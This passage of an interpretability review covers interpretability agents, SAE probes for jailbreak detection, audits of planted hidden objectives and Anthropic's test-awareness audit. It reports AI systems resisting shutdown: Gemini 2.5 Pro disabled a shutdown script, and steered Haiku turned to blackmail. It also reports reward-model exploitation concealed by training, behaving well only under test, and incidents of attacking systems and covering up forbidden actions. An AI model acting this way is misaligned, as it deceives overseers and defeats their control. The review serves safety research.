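| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The results in the first column are less impressive than they look, because there were only five types of role and an agent that always chose the most common one would have been right 44 percent of the time. When the agents had to describe each component's role in words, the best average score was 0.59 out of 1.

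All 84 circuits were designed to have a short explanation, so these failures reflect the agents' limited skill, and better models may succeed. The three stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, but then designed incomplete tests or wrote code that failed. The benchmark can't show what an agent would do with part of a network that has no short explanation.

Khan and colleagues also tested the AI systems on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, uses to add three numbers. Claude correctly described 8 of the circuit's 10 components and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini described only one correctly, often because it mistook components that only correlated with the answer for causes of it.

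An agent can reach a correct answer without finding it by experiment. Khan and colleagues let Claude work without the prescribed steps on 31 of the small transformers. It identified the task just as often as with them, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the model.

Another problem is that an AI system may recall a published explanation instead of working it out. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explain the components of six published circuits. Its explanations often matched those of the human researchers. But when they asked Claude about the "Mary" and "John" circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their functions from memory. The agent did also use its experimental results, since it did much worse once shuffled values made up more than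 70 percent of them. Even so, the agent did about as well overall when it ran its own experiments as Claude did when given a fixed set of results in a single request.

The published answers aren't always right either. Earlier researchers described one attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the previous word received the most attention only 42 percent of the time.

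They therefore proposed a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. Groups of heads chosen by human experts passed this test much better than random groups, and the agent's groups usually fell in between. The test can show that heads belong together, but not that a description of their job is true.

### Trusting the explainer

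Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser is itself a black box. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a statement, and the verbaliser could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The problem is worse when an explanation is too long for anyone to read, because people would have to rely on one unexplained network to describe another.

One reply is that checking an explanation can be much easier than finding it. Discovering how OpenAI's sparse model counts brackets took skilled work, but anyone can run the model on a long nested list to see whether it makes the predicted mistake. If AI systems state their explanations as predictions like this, people can check them without trusting the systems that wrote them. Proofs are even better because a simple program can check them, no matter who wrote them.

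This reply works best for claims about particular inputs, because checking a circuit on all inputs may require a search too long to finish. Researchers have used proofs only on tiny networks. Running a network on sample inputs could check ARC's machine-usable estimates for common behaviours, but not for rare failures.

The check also has to be independent of the explainer. Dingeto had a program edit false descriptions to improve their reconstruction scores, and this removed about 87 percent of the scoring penalty for falsehood. A separate linear probe, a simple formula that reads one fact from the activations, still distinguished true claims from false ones in 95 percent of comparisons, but only in a model that Dingeto had trained to keep those facts easy to read. In an ordinary version of the model, the probe did no better than chance. The method can therefore check only the facts that someone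 chose in advance.

An explainer can also leave things out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe that trigger, even when other methods can detect it. Checking every statement in the explanation would not reveal the omission.

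## Practical tests, and what researchers now expect explanations to achieve

Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps them do something, such as catch a harmful request or find a flaw planted in a model. These tests are easy to score because researchers know the right answer in advance, but a method can pass one and still leave nearly all of the model unexplained. Results from such tests helped persuade Google DeepMind's team to give up on complete reverse-engineering.

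### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which flags a prompt if a weighted sum of the model's activations exceeds a threshold. Researchers set the weights using prompts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

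A probe can learn a pattern that happens to hold in its training examples but not elsewhere. If most of the harmful prompts in those examples were long, the probe might partly detect length and miss a short harmful prompt. The researchers expected that a probe limited to a few SAE features would avoid this mistake, since each feature should represent one recognisable concept. They tested this on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training.

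The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Separating the training examples took a probe with about 20 SAE features, since a single feature was not enough, and that probe did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the new jailbreaks when given the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so some of the information it needed was in the part that SAEs fail to reconstruct.

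Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with simpler ones under difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the probes researchers could choose from for each dataset did not consistently improve results. The team had been more optimistic in an earlier post, partly because SAE features seemed to help people notice mislabelled data and misleading patterns, but ordinary probes turned out to do that about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that newer SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately but have not improved correspondingly on these tasks.

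These results count against SAEs only where someone already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. An SAE needs no labels, so it can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind's team still values SAEs for this, citing features that represent whether a model knows facts about a particular person.

### Steering a model

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. If SAE features are the concepts a model uses, they should be good directions to steer with. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this by steering Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters to include a given concept in their answers. An AI judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The combined score was zero if any of the three was zero.

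Asking the model to mention the concept scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with SAE features scored about 0.17. Part of the gap came from the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), found that steering scores rose two- to threefold when researchers discarded features with little effect on the model's output.

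Anthropic met the same problem in a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to use blackmail. The researchers strengthened, one at a time, several features that seemed to be about desperation, and only one made Haiku resort to blackmail. Its connections to later features suggested that it concerned acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. This is a single example, but an auditor choosing a feature by its label could easily have chosen one that did not lead to blackmail.

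### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers have also hoped that finding where a model stores a fact would tell them where to change it. One method, causal tracing, adds random noise to a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see where doing so recovers the answer. Early results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, and other experiments showed that editing the weights there could make a model answer as if the tower were in Rome.

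*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared where causal tracing located each fact with how well edits to that fact worked at different layers. For many facts, tracing identified layers other than the ones researchers usually edited, yet the usual edits worked. Some layers were better for editing than others, but knowing where tracing had located a particular fact added almost nothing to a prediction of where an edit would succeed. This can happen because information about a fact's subject passes through many layers on its way to the answer, and an edit can replace it at any of them, including layers that had little to do with retrieving it.

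In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues looked for the components that retrieve a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, rather than any component whose activations affect the answer. When they edited only those components, the changes held up better when they asked for the fact in a different format, and it was harder to retrain the model to give the old answer. Knowing what a component does can therefore help researchers edit a model, even if it doesn't help to know only that the component affects the answer.

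### Audits of models with planted flaws

In an audit, researchers give a model a flaw and ask people who haven't been told what it is to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the automatic graders that companies use in training. For example, the model had learned that these graders gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

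Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The result shows that the extra access helped, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the training data contained documents about the graders' habits that a team could find by keyword search. Only one team was in the restricted condition, so skill and luck could also have made a difference. Barez and colleagues describe the exercise as a stand-in for finding a goal that a future model has developed without anyone planting it, but such a goal might leave no documents to find.

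*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 models, 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and an AI agent as the auditor. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only tested the model from outside, using a wide variety of prompts written by other AI systems. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but didn't improve the agent's audits, so part of the difficulty was in using the evidence.

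### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The best-known practical success came in 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving or harming people to reach a goal, had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only when it thought someone was checking.

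Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, then reran the tests while subtracting it. A standard way to find such a direction is to take the average activations on prompts that look like tests and subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. With the direction subtracted, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent.

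The 8 percent figure does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. It could be too low, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, or too high, because changing activations can disturb a model in other ways. Subtracting random directions of the same size is one way to check for such disturbances. But the audit showed that the original 0 percent could not be relied on, which is what Anthropic most needed to know before the release.

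It did so with very little explanation. Barez and colleagues point out that the study doesn't fully explain how the model recognises a test. One direction was enough, out of the many thousands of features a large model has, and the researchers didn't need to understand the rest of the network. SAEs, which the field had spent years on, did no better here than the simple difference between averages. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, described the case as influential.

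### The pragmatic position

Nanda's team gave its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team argued that all the practical successes so far had come from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. It also thought very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, leaving little time for a method that needed decades.

The team's other reason was that researchers easily fool themselves. It had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs and had measured its progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful, so the team couldn't tell from better scores whether it was making real progress. It learned much more from trying to put SAEs to practical use. The team now recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, choosing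 a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first.

Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning and change its instructions, without examining its internals. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied.

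Critics of the pragmatic approach argue that nobody can plan the most important discoveries this way. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before thinking of them, and considering only ideas that would have an impact within ten years. Nanda's team concedes that the critics might be right, and its members disagree about how much open-ended research to do. They think some researchers should pursue it, but that too many already do because they enjoy it. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a new direction is working.

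A task can also be a poor measure of what matters. The team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes down its intention to lie. It would do very well on a test full of such cases but fail against a model that deceives more carefully.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* a few days later, as his personal view, not that of OpenAI's team. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message gives the programmer a little information, but together they can mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state at each step, often reveals several false assumptions at once. Full understanding would be like a debugger for a network, and would matter most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it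 is only pretending to be.

Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will stop working than someone who knows only that it has worked so far. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is open to this criticism, since a later model might recognise tests in a way that subtracting one direction doesn't affect.

The steps towards full understanding can be measured, according to Gao, even though nobody has a watertight definition of it. He suggests two kinds of test:

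- **Features.** Researchers predict each feature's activations from its written label, as in automated labelling, but then put the predictions into the model in place of the real activations. The less the model's performance suffers, the better the labels.
- **Circuits.** Researchers replace an activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. In the invented model from the first section, suppose the explanation is that one head carries only the country. Its output for "Lyon" should then be interchangeable with its output for "Marseille". If the swap changes the prediction, the head carries something else too.

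No existing method passes the strictest forms of these tests. Gao sees this as an opportunity, because researchers can move to stricter tests as their methods improve. He hopes this will lead first to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that researchers will learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. The sparse models he helped build are a first attempt. They cost too much to replace advanced models, but he thinks they could reveal patterns that make larger networks easier to explain.

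Nanda's team holds projects on tiny models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard than other projects, because researchers can easily spend their time on quirks that more advanced models don't share. The evidence on whether findings transfer is mixed, since the steps of a circuit often recur in larger models but the details change.

A commenter on Gao's post gives another argument for the ambitious aim. Once developers have a signal of bad behaviour, such as an alarm from a probe, they will be tempted to train or select models that don't trigger it. Some of those models will behave better, but others will still behave badly without triggering the signal. A developer who understands what went wrong could correct the cause instead. The commenter suggests that full understanding might also be harder to evade, but accepts that reaching it may take ten years and a great deal of work by AI systems.

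### Whether an answer about a model needs the whole model

The most serious objection to Gao's aim, discussed in the first section, is another commenter's argument that a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns an answer.

Because of self-repair and opposing heads, the same commenter doubts even the more modest aim of getting answers that are much more reliable than those from practical methods, though not certain. The commenter also asks why anyone would call this aim "ambitious" when it sounds like the pragmatic one. The two sides may largely agree on what to do next, since the commenter wants most of the research Gao recommends to continue.

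How much of a model researchers must explain depends on the question. To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, they can change that awareness and observe the result, without explaining the rest of the model. But assurance that no prompt could make the model sabotage its user's code would require accounting for the whole network, because a mechanism anywhere in it could cause the sabotage.

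Even then, researchers might not have to explain every part if they could put a limit on how much the unexplained parts can change the output. Suppose the parts they understand always put the score for refusing a dangerous request at least 5 points above the score for complying. If everything else can shift the difference by at most 3 points, the model always refuses, even if no one knows what the other parts are for.

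The limit is hard to establish because many small contributions from the rest of the network could add up, like the leftover errors that weakened the proofs about tiny networks. People can reasonably assume that these contributions mostly cancel out for everyday purposes, but not when they are worried about a hidden mechanism, because training or an attacker may have arranged the contributions to add up on a particular prompt.

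The objection is therefore right about assurance, but it doesn't make full understanding worthless as a research goal, because every part of a model that researchers explain leaves less for them to put a limit on. The objection also applies more to people than to computers, which is one reason ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use. Practical methods avoid the objection only because they don't offer assurance. A developer who relied on them to rule out sabotage would face the same question about the rest of the model.

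### Starting from high-level representations

Hendrycks doubted the value of mechanistic interpretability for years before Google DeepMind's team changed direction, but he still supports studying models' internals. He and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, starting with representations that are spread across many neurons and correspond to something people care about, such as honesty. In representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop, researchers compare a model's activations when it is told to be honest and when it is told to lie, then use the difference to monitor or steer the model.

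His best argument is the comparison with the weather and human psychology, which people study without tracing every part. The Sonnet 4.5 audit also fits his approach better than it fits the older programme of features and circuits, because the researchers started with a high-level concept and never broke it down into parts.

But a direction depends on the examples used to find it. If the prompts that looked like tests were also more formal than the others, the difference between the averages would partly represent formality. Researchers can notice this by trying the direction on other texts, as the BERT study did with neurons, but they can't be sure they've thought of every such difference. They also have to choose a concept before they can look for it, so they could miss a dangerous tendency that nobody thought to write contrasting prompts for.

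### An MRI for AI

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more demanding goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants something like a very precise and accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal what is going on inside a model, and he wants it before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Developers would use it to check models for tendencies to deceive people or seek power, even when nothing seems wrong. Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

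A scan is attractive because it might find an inactive mechanism for sabotage, so testers wouldn't have to provoke the behaviour. Without a scan, they can observe sabotage only if they happen to give the model a prompt that triggers it, and a model that recognises tests may never sabotage anything during one.

The following month, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current method of studying a model's internals or behaviour seemed likely to detect deception reliably in a system more capable than people. He thought interpretability should be one of several imperfect safeguards. If one safeguard missed a fifth of deceptive models and another missed a quarter, the two together would miss only a twentieth, provided their failures were unrelated. But their failures might be related, because a model that hides its intentions well might defeat both.

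Nobody can yet say how reliable such a scan would be. To measure how often it misses flaws, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, and for now those are mostly models with deliberately planted flaws. A scan that found 95 percent of planted flaws might find a very different share of the flaws that arise by themselves. The comparison with medicine suggests a more modest goal than the one Amodei describes. Doctors find tumours with MRI scans without being able to explain how the brain works, and they don't treat a clear scan as proof that a patient is healthy.

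### Changes of position in late 2026

In the December 2026 update, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team has moved towards present-day safety work because it increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect future models. The team is also studying models at several levels of abstraction, whereas it once concentrated on breaking them down into components.

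One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Advanced models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The simple method that explained Gemini's behaviour in the shutdown experiment would help little with a model that did not write out its reasoning. Lindsey concludes that monitors that read activations directly are now more urgent.

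The other reason is that Claude and other AI systems have caused real incidents, in which they attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was considering when it acted and what led it to act, and its activations may contain evidence that its words do not. They need to explain only one event, not the whole network, although without an account of the whole network they may miss a contributing cause.

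Nanda, who led the study that reverse-engineered how a network does modular addition, has changed his position just as markedly. Both he and Lindsey now accept partial explanations, but neither claims to have shown that complete ones are impossible. Nanda's team writes that it can't rule out the ambitious approach succeeding with enough time and investment, and that it would welcome any complex method shown to work.

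Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has instead become more optimistic. He had feared that networks were too tangled to study without first separating their features, but he now thinks researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of his evidence comes from image-recognition networks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but in a version with newer design elements, trained on the same data and no larger, 99 to 100 percent were. He wants researchers to go back to studying neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale.

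Cammarata's essay has attracted interest outside the field. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest shows that some people in the industry still think the ambitious aim is worth paying for, but it isn't evidence that the aim is achievable.

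In a response to Goodfire's research, testingthewaters writes that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability because they worried that language models would encounter situations unlike their training data and do something harmful that nobody had foreseen. Readable neurons help with this only if the explanations of them still hold in those situations. A neuron might have one clear function on every ordinary text researchers examine and a different effect on the rare prompt that leads to harm.
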